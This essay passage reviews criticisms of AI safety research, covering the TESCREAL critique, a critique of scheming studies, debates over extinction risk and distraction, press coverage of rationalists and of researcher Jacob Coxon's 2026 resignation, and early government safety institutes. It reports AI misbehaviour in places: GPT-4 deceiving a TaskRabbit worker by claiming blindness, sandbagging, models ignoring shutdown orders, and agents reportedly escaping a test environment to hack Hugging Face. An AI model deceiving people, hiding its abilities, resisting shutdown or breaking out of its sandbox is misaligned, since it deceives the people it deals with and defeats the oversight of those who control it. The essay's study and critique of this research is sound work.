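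The summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind the race for human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of that tradition are still widespread among the people building such AI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its doomers to the TESCREAL ideologies.

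Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but his views on breeding don't affect whether a correlation is calculated correctly. Similarly, people don't need to know anything about transhumanism to investigate whether a machine trained to maximise a reward will find harmful ways of getting it.

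An idea's history is relevant when its proponents ask others to trust their judgement, because it may have shaped the intuitions behind their forecasts. History can also help critics find an assumption that an argument still depends on. Gebru and Torres think the TESCREAL ideologies inherited the eugenicists' conception of intelligence as a single quantity by which to rank people. Some arguments about superintelligence do treat intelligence as one scale that extends beyond humans, with power increasing along it. Critics can challenge this assumption directly, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on it. An AI could be dangerous because it was good at hacking and planning, even if general intelligence were a meaningless idea.

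The field's origins have more bearing on its values. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is a judgement about priorities, which no experiment can settle. Silva and Oduro argue that such judgements treat the well-being of a white elite as that of humanity, so that harm to Black people counts as bias rather than catastrophe.

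Silva and Oduro's results partly support this. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Some of this gap exists because Silva and Oduro generally classified work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge the problem and added checks that don't depend on the classification.

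The findings show neglect of race, but they don't show that eugenics caused that neglect. Silva and Oduro found only 30 papers that focused on race among the about 53,000 accepted by the four machine learning conferences in the sample. Most machine learning researchers have nothing to do with extropianism. The discipline's preference for problems with a numerical score seems a likelier explanation, and it would apply to safety researchers too.

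Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Yet both expect the future to become very strange very quickly, and both think AI is one of the technologies that will determine it. The acronym can help an outsider see their shared assumptions, much as "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant see what Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

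Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they care about the far future, while others will worry more about something else. This seems right about the risk itself but is less convincing as an account of the whole dispute, since two people could agree on a 5% chance of extinction and still disagree about how much present injustice to tolerate while trying to reduce it.

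### Scheming machines and signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a more useful criticism. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko was said to know over a thousand signs. By 1978 many researchers believed they would soon be able to converse with other species. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared their hopes and imagined taking a chimpanzee named Nim to Africa as an interpreter. Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and when he played back the tapes, he found that the trainers had been prompting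 Nim without realising it. Nim's longest utterance was sixteen signs asking for an orange, in no particular order. After Terrace published the results, funders withdrew from the whole field.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the studies of scheming. Researchers rely on anecdotes, often have no control condition, do not define what would count as scheming, and describe the results in terms that imply the model has intentions. In one anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", where a model hides its abilities, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to do so, so the results could not rule out that the models were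 simply following instructions.

Other experiments give a model two conflicting orders, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to let itself be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model might waver similarly if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. Nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. They are right that the menacing scenario adds no evidence about the model's motives. But a system that sometimes ignores an order to shut down is a problem even if it is only confused, so the experiments may still matter for safety even when they don't show scheming.

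These are criticisms of method, and anyone can check them against the studies. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the field's membership, warning of groupthink in a "tight-knit community" of overlapping authors. Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography makes that a reasonable concern. Groupthink is a reason to ask other people to replicate the work, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. Terrace, for example, who exposed the errors in ape-language research, was a believer who kept better records. An outsider could have correctly accused the researchers of being too attached to their chimpanzees, but that would not have shown whether Nim could use language.

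Fear of being fooled has also led scientists to wrong conclusions. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how researchers who feared anthropomorphism long refused to credit animals with complex thought, then found it in apes, crows and octopuses. In a recent experiment described in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, Kanzi, a bonobo who communicated through symbols, seemed to understand pretend actions. Sceptics of AI scheming could make the same mistake.

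Summerfield and colleagues praise the field for sharing code and data, and note that more of its researchers are using control conditions and registering their analyses in advance. The studies they criticise date from 2025 or earlier and tested models that are now old, so the criticism may not apply to later work.

### Speculation in peer-reviewed research

The most systematic support for the charge of speculation comes from a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology in Switzerland and Germany. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for publications that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records and kept 81 after removing duplicates and articles that were not mainly about the subject. At least two of them read each article, looking for undefended assumptions.

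Bareis and colleagues found that some writers predicted that AI would become conscious without explaining how, and one expected it to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Many went from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence without defining the latter. Others calculated the probability of events that nobody has observed, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesswork look precise. Hardly any considered the chips, money, data centres and politics that advanced AI would depend on. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception. He argued that physical limits and diminishing returns would slow AI's growth, and he wanted extraordinary evidence for the claim that machines will one day exceed people as far as people exceed mice.

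This is a serious criticism. Bareis and colleagues chose these databases because they expected strict peer review to guarantee well-argued work, and in their view it often didn't. But they don't report how many of the 81 articles made each mistake, and instead use phrases such as "a considerable proportion". They also had no comparison group, so a reader can't tell whether this literature is more speculative than, for example, articles about the future of nuclear fusion.

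The articles are also a poor sample of AI catastrophic risk research. The review covered only peer-reviewed work, not preprints or forum posts, and searched for phrases about catastrophe or loss of control. It would have missed a technical paper on reward hacking that used none of those phrases. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed part of the literature, but they still conclude that the predicted futures are closer to "wishful worries" (problems it would be nice to have) than to problems policymakers should prioritise.

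That conclusion is too strong. Bad arguments for a danger are evidence that the danger is small only if good arguments, if they existed, would surely have turned up in the places searched. Elsewhere, Bareis and colleagues list Andreessen among the people who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Brennan describes him as a fierce opponent of slowing AI down. This mistake is easy to make when a critic treats everyone who talks about superintelligence as one group.

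The critics make a better argument when they ask for more attention to material conditions. A forecast that accounts for chips and electricity might put dangerous AI further in the future, or it might show that there are few material obstacles to it.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and suggested that they benefit technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

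Price (2023), a philosopher at Cambridge, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The more damage a failure would do, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A possible loss a thousand times larger than another deserves as much attention even at a thousandth of the probability. Price compared this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With extinction, wrongly ignoring a real danger is by far the worse error, so the burden falls on people who want to set the danger aside.

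Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA officials were "appalled" by the recommendation to delay, and managers at the company that made the boosters overruled their own engineers. NASA's management put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests a far stricter limit for a danger to the whole species, with commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude maximum.

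The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, which is 500,000 times that limit. Even if those researchers overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be much too high to dismiss. One objection is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price answers that expert estimates for AI, such as these, are far from tiny, and that people should ask how much expertise lies behind a warning.

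Price is not neutral, as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It rebuts the editorial's dismissal of the risk. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about distraction, because someone can agree that a risk deserves serious study and still think it gets too much money and attention. Price replies that people should care about both kinds of risk and that good regulation has to deal with both. This is true, but it leaves open how a regulator with ten staff should divide their time between the two.

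Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm, or a benefit, and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

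The experiments count against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry. But they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and the critics are more concerned about budgets, laws and researchers' careers, which are limited even if worry isn't.

There is little sign that safety has crowded out ethics at conferences. Silva and Oduro found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Paper counts cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable.

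Critics have a better case when they point to AI companies' policies. The leading developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities would oblige them to act. According to Silva and Oduro, these mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and few contain any threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Companies can more easily overlook a harm that has no threshold, and people who worry about catastrophe helped to popularise this kind of framework. Still, it isn't clear that the companies would have made binding commitments on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

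### How much does agreement from outsiders add?

Defenders of the field often reply to all these criticisms by pointing to eminent scientists who share the worry and did not come from the rationalist community. Price mentions Stuart Russell, who gave the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, as someone far from the fringes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have been the usual examples since 2023.

Such agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't. One warning should then triple the odds that the danger is real, and a second, independent warning should triple them again, to nine times the original odds. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the odds should stay at three times the original.

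Hinton and Bengio fall somewhere in between. They did not owe their careers to effective altruist donors, and after decades of working with the technology, they could judge for themselves how fast it was improving. Their opinion on whether very capable AI is coming is therefore fairly independent. Their independence is more doubtful on whether such AI would escape control, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had been publishing arguments about that for years. A scientist who finds a published argument convincing has checked it, which gives it some support, but has not arrived at it independently.

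Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who raised the worry in the 1960s, were more plausibly independent. But neither had seen a modern AI system, so their agreement supports the general idea but is little evidence about current risks.

The same reasoning applies to experts who disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly ridiculed the fear of extinction in 2023, and Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides. Citing only the two worried laureates would be selective. Agreement from outsiders does show that a competent person can come to worry about extinction without joining a movement, which is enough to answer critics who explain the worry entirely by believers' social ties.

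### Working on the same problems

Several researchers who have studied the split want the two camps to work together. Bristow and colleagues recommend institutions with separate teams for different concerns, broad collaborations, experiments on disputed claims, and ways for the public to contribute. They also ask people to be "surprising validators" by saying when they agree with the other side. Summerfield and colleagues do this to some extent by criticising the research while taking the risk seriously. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks with reviewers from both camps, and tests that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats groups of people fairly.

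Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for problems that the camps already share. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of AI companies and safety organisations. Both groups were studying how to explain what AI systems do, design reliable benchmarks, prevent malicious use, and address weak governance, though often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted to use them to prevent failures.

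Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a computer program to measure how similar the titles and abstracts were in meaning. The two literatures have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. The researchers warn that AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike, may be partly responsible.

Silva and Oduro found no such movement on the question they cared about, which was whether safety papers mention harm to people. About 11% did in both 2020 to 2022 and 2023 to 2025. The two studies used different collections of papers, but both findings could easily be correct. Safety and ethics researchers now study the same language models, so they would naturally use more of the same words even if safety researchers still rarely ask who gets hurt.

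Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who support cooperation, concede that some disagreements may be impossible to resolve, and that a compromise can weaken regulation or give a company an excuse to do nothing. Confrontation may be better in such cases. They therefore recommend starting with shared problems and leaving philosophical differences for later.

One well-documented problem of this kind is that filters for toxic language, and some of the training that makes models behave as their developers intend, can work badly for speakers of African American English. These safety measures harm the people using them, yet Silva and Oduro found that the papers reporting the harm presented it as a matter of ethics.

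## How have journalists treated the rationalist connection?

Few journalists can check a claim about superintelligence themselves, so they have a practical reason to ask who is making it. Some have used the rationalist community to explain why certain people think AI could kill everyone, and others to suggest that nobody needs to listen to them. Often, journalists have focused on the community simply because it made a better story than its beliefs did.

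### Basilisks, workshops and a deleted blog

Early profiles usually focused on the community itself. In 2014 Slate introduced many readers to LessWrong through Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the idea on the site, which made it more attractive to reporters. Sam Frank wrote about "apocalyptic libertarians" for Harper's in 2015, and a year later Jennifer Kahn attended a rationalist self-improvement workshop for the New York Times Magazine. Readers learned much more about how rationalists talked and lived than about whether they were right about AI. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom was an exception, because he set out Bostrom's arguments and asked AI researchers about them.

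The relationship soured over Slate Star Codex, the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote under his first and middle names. In June 2020 he deleted the blog because Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter preparing an article about it, had told him the paper would print his surname. Alexander said this would endanger him and harm his work with patients, and thousands of people signed a petition supporting him. He published his surname himself in January 2021, when he started a new blog.

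Metz's article appeared the following month under the headline "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". He presented the blog as a window into how powerful people in technology think. He mentioned the community's fear of AI and its links to OpenAI and DeepMind, but gave readers little help in judging whether that fear was justified. He also wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, not race. Metz was using the community to explain the technology industry, but many rationalists thought he was discrediting them by association, and some became wary of reporters in general.

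### FTX and the *Time* essay

Before November 2022, effective altruism was good publicity for Sam Bankman-Fried. Progressive Hub complains that reporters celebrated him in the months before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. One of its examples is a New York Times profile that traced his "pragmatic style" to his parents' study of utilitarianism and noted his admiration for the philosopher Peter Singer. After the collapse, reporters cited the same philosophy to explain how he could have justified taking customers' money.

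Some journalists had ties to the people and ideas they covered. Kelsey Piper of Vox published messages in which Bankman-Fried seemed to dismiss his own talk of ethics as a game. Piper's section of Vox was inspired by effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded it a grant, which Vox disclosed.

FTX's collapse hurt effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* found that the movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150, while new giving pledges fell by roughly 70%. These figures can't separate the effect of the press coverage from that of the fraud. The lasting change for AI safety was that reporters began covering its funding. In 2023 a Washington Post subtitle described "a billionaire-backed movement" that was "recruiting college students to fight killer AI".

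When *Time* published an essay by Yudkowsky in March 2023, it introduced him as a decision theorist who was "widely regarded as a founder of the field" and didn't mention the rationalists. The early profiles had done the opposite, presenting a subculture rather than a credential. At a White House briefing the day after the essay appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people in the room laughed. Much of the later argument concerned his willingness to bomb data centres and risk nuclear war to enforce a ban. It was fair to question that, but whether AI is dangerous is a separate issue.

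### Six deaths and a bestseller

In January 2025 someone stabbed an elderly landlord to death in California, and three days later a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. Investigators connected both deaths to the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who had fallen out with the Bay Area rationalists years earlier. This was a crime story with no bearing on AI, and reporters used rationalist ideas mainly to explain how the group had become so extreme. Those ideas can be only part of the explanation, because many thousands of people read the same blogs and hurt nobody.

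The connection still comes up in arguments about AI. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) mentions a "splinter sect" whose members "have been linked to six deaths". The Chinese outlet Huxiu republished the essay two days later as *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), with a summary that made the stronger claim that the sect took its theories directly from rationalist doctrine and caused at least six killings. Two of the six dead were associated with the group. The landlord shot one during what prosecutors call an earlier attack on him, and the other died in Vermont.

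Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that September, dealt directly with its argument. David Shariatmadari took the case seriously in the Guardian, while Clara Collier attacked its reasoning in Asterisk, a magazine with many rationalist readers. Sigal Samuel used the rationalist community to explain the claim, arguing in Vox that Yudkowsky and Soares were offering a worldview more than an argument. In the Atlantic, Adam Becker treated them as doomsayers whose warnings help the industry they oppose.

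The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with fewer than a hundred followers on X, posted seven messages on the site from a park bench in San Francisco. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said he had resigned because both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

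Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

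Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the thread had more than 115 million views by the next day, and paddo counted 169 million on 13 September. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read it carefully. Even so, the thread drew far more views than earlier posts like it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and drew about a million.

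Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than they did. The public had meanwhile turned against data centres, so many people were ready to hear bad news about AI. Fortune (2026) also cites recent news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

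Most of the first reports concentrated on what Coxon had said. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, specified that Coxon had called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under, but not fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. For Scientific American, Peter Hall asked security specialists about the warning in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. They argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

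Other outlets were already more interested in Coxon himself, who had a Wikipedia article within a day. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly", but The Information ran the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* and Gizmodo ran *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

Reporters also looked for a motive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says people widely treated Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or clever fear marketing shortly before Anthropic's IPO. Coxon could answer the charge of marketing unusually well because he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

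### Tracing him to London

A week after the resignation, writers began to look into Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) summarized his findings as "long-time AGI doomer invades Big Tech". Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London institution for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly received effective altruist grants. In 2022 he reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel concluded that Coxon had joined the companies to change them from within and had timed his exit for effect.

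These ties are relevant because many people had heard Coxon's story as one about an ordinary engineer frightened by his own work, but they don't establish the plan Goertzel describes. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, which would be unusual work for someone sent to slow their development, and a former colleague described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher". Goertzel himself builds AI meant to match human intelligence and was once director of research at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute.

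The Journal published its own profile around 17 September, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) retells it at length. After Cambridge, Coxon drifted into London's rationalist community and lived at Newspeak House. Logan Graham, who now runs security testing at Anthropic, was also around there. Coxon said he identified with rationalist thinking but rejected some of the associated habits, such as polyamory and veganism.

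The profile used the rationalist community to explain Coxon, but its details show the limits of that explanation. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, years before he met the London rationalists, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released as he was graduating, got him excited about AI. A reporter could have traced his career to competitive mathematics about as convincingly as to Newspeak House. He had competed for Britain in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of his six teammates went on to work at AI companies. One of them, Joe Benton, had published a similar warning in August.

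There is better evidence that Coxon had help with publicity. The Journal ran an exclusive on his resignation the same evening, so he had evidently spoken to the paper in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-wrote *AI 2027*, had encouraged him during a walk in Berkeley to resign, and people in AI safety spread the thread within minutes. On 24 September the technology outlet Pirate Wires claimed that a public relations firm with several prominent AI safety clients had booked his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the claim in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources. If they were right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which is a reason to trust him less about himself but doesn't affect Hubinger's agreement.

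Other writers focused on the community itself. Duncan opens with Coxon, then describes a winter ceremony in a Berkeley music hall, rationalist workshops that former participants called coercive, and the group's love affairs. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to experts who ignore drones falling on people because they worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones.

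Greenwood and Duncan both try to discredit people more than arguments, but each also makes a serious point about regulation. Greenwood fears that the experts chosen to oversee AI companies will be friends of the companies' employees. By Huxiu's account, Duncan wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision. Someone who is sure that AI threatens extinction should want these safeguards too.

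### Josh Marshall's distinction

Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, tries to work out how much the origin of the warning should matter in *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published on the site on 17 September. He admits that he lacks the knowledge to judge the dangers of AI. He has read the Journal's profile, and it bothers him that so many of the people predicting disaster are effective altruists, rationalists or longtermists. He considers the popular versions of their ideas "absurd and nonsensical". Even so, he writes, "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", where ERL is his abbreviation for the three movements.

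This reasoning is sound. A reader who decides that a witness is unreliable should return to what they thought before the witness spoke, and has no reason to become more confident that the witness is wrong. Someone who had no opinion about AI in August and distrusts everybody like Coxon should still have no opinion, and should look for evidence elsewhere.

Marshall is less careful about how much of the warning about AI comes from these movements. He places Coxon's "formative years" among London's rationalists, but according to the Journal, Coxon's interest in the danger began at school. He also treats three movements as one, much as Brennan complained that Torres does. The rationalists may seem to dominate the warnings partly because reporters know to call them.

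A writer for the conservative Daily Wire reached a similar position despite having very different politics. The writer called the episode "an op", and Elon Musk called it a "psy-op", but the writer added that people should still take the concerns seriously, even if those raising them had bad motives.

### What researchers have counted

These articles are memorable and may not be typical. Researchers have done little to measure the rest of the coverage. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale study of how people discuss AI "remains relatively small".

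The most useful figures come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 16,312 that reported some harm and summarised each harm in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

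| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in fourteen articles that reported a harm, or just under 3% of all the articles collected. Outlets rated as right-biased mentioned it more often than left-biased ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). These figures are rough, partly because the model's categories often differed from those of the human coders. The team could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so some leading newspapers are probably missing.

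*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's companion study of six countries, looked more closely at American outlets. Right-biased outlets covering the safety of AI systems tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones wrote about present failures such as weak guardrails. The team supports this contrast with examples but gives no counts.

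Raw totals can give a different impression, because coverage of AI was growing so fast after ChatGPT that, as *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out, almost any related topic would have taken up more space. In June 2023, for example, a writer on a University of Nottingham blog searched a newspaper database for articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000.

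Studies of who gets quoted highlight companies rather than rationalists. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British coverage in which 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Tech Policy Press similarly finds that New York Times coverage centres on the technology industry. Such a study would count someone like Hubinger as an industry source regardless of which blogs he reads.

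None of these studies counts how often reporters mention a source's ties to effective altruism or the rationalists, or how often they use the word "doomer". All the news they cover predates the Zizian arrests and Coxon. The impression that journalists now pay more attention to the community is therefore based on prominent examples.

### Two complaints about the press

One complaint is that journalists amplified a well-funded fringe. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* found that reporters rarely mentioned Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, the biggest funders of the warnings. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

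The content analysis is evidence against the idea that extinction dominated the news, at least until late 2024. But one essay in *Time* may have more influence than a hundred short reports, so an idea can be prominent without appearing often. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Co-author João Magalhães thinks the newspapers' main fault was presenting AI as inevitable, which helped the technology companies. The complaint about funding is stronger, because readers deserved to know who paid for an organisation they were hearing from, and until FTX failed they often weren't told.

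The other complaint is that reporters write about personalities instead of arguments. Alexander's supporters said so in 2021, and the coverage of Coxon gives them more evidence. It included the details that he once helped to buy hundreds of chicken nuggets with leftover food vouchers and that he isn't a vegan. Coxon shares some of the blame with his sources and interviewers. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, when CBS News asked him about the danger, he said that a very advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", which gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

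Both complaints can be right, because a reporter can repeat a warning without testing it and then profile the person who gave it. Disclosing a source's funding takes a sentence or two, which leaves room to examine the source's claim. In Coxon's case, a reporter could investigate the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had disclosed, without knowing where anyone had lived in 2021.

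## How have governments treated the field and its connections?

Governments can hire people to test claims about AI models that reporters can seldom test themselves. The British and American governments began doing this in 2023. They recruited heavily from the AI safety community because few others had worked on the problem. The community's connections became a political issue almost immediately.

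### Access in London and Washington

In the spring of 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the advisory board, alongside the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's research centre that later became METR, was an early partner. That September, Politico's Laurie Clarke described such links in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*.

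In November Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good had broken codes during the war. In a speech the week before, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned privacy, fairness and bias, which made it easier for governments with other worries to sign. More than a hundred campaigners, unions and academics called the summit a missed opportunity, because the organisers had invited so few of the people AI was already affecting.

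In Washington, the field gained access to government through fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries largely with money from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon's fellows were working for committees that would write AI law, and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to the risk of extinction, and that licensing rules would favour the leading AI companies, to which Open Philanthropy had personal ties. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the programme had no policy goals of its own, did not screen applicants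 for belief in long-term AI risks, and included fellows who disagreed about them.

Bordelon established where Horizon's fellows worked, which is easier to document than whether they changed any law. Outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades, and two months after Bordelon's report, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows through a different programme. Horizon's arrangement was therefore ordinary, though a senator taking advice on AI would still want to know who paid the adviser.

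### Bodies that answer to scientists and ministers

At the Bletchley summit, the British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the Americans announced their own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Both institutes fit David Guston's description of a boundary organisation because they are accountable to politicians and scientists.

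Ministers want to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power station. Researchers want to study such models before release, and companies are more willing to lend an unreleased model to a government than to a professor. Companies therefore give the institutes early access, and specialists there test whether the model will give dangerous help or what it can do without supervision. They report to the company and to officials, and publish some of their findings. Neither institute received the power to block a release, which helps explain why companies cooperated.

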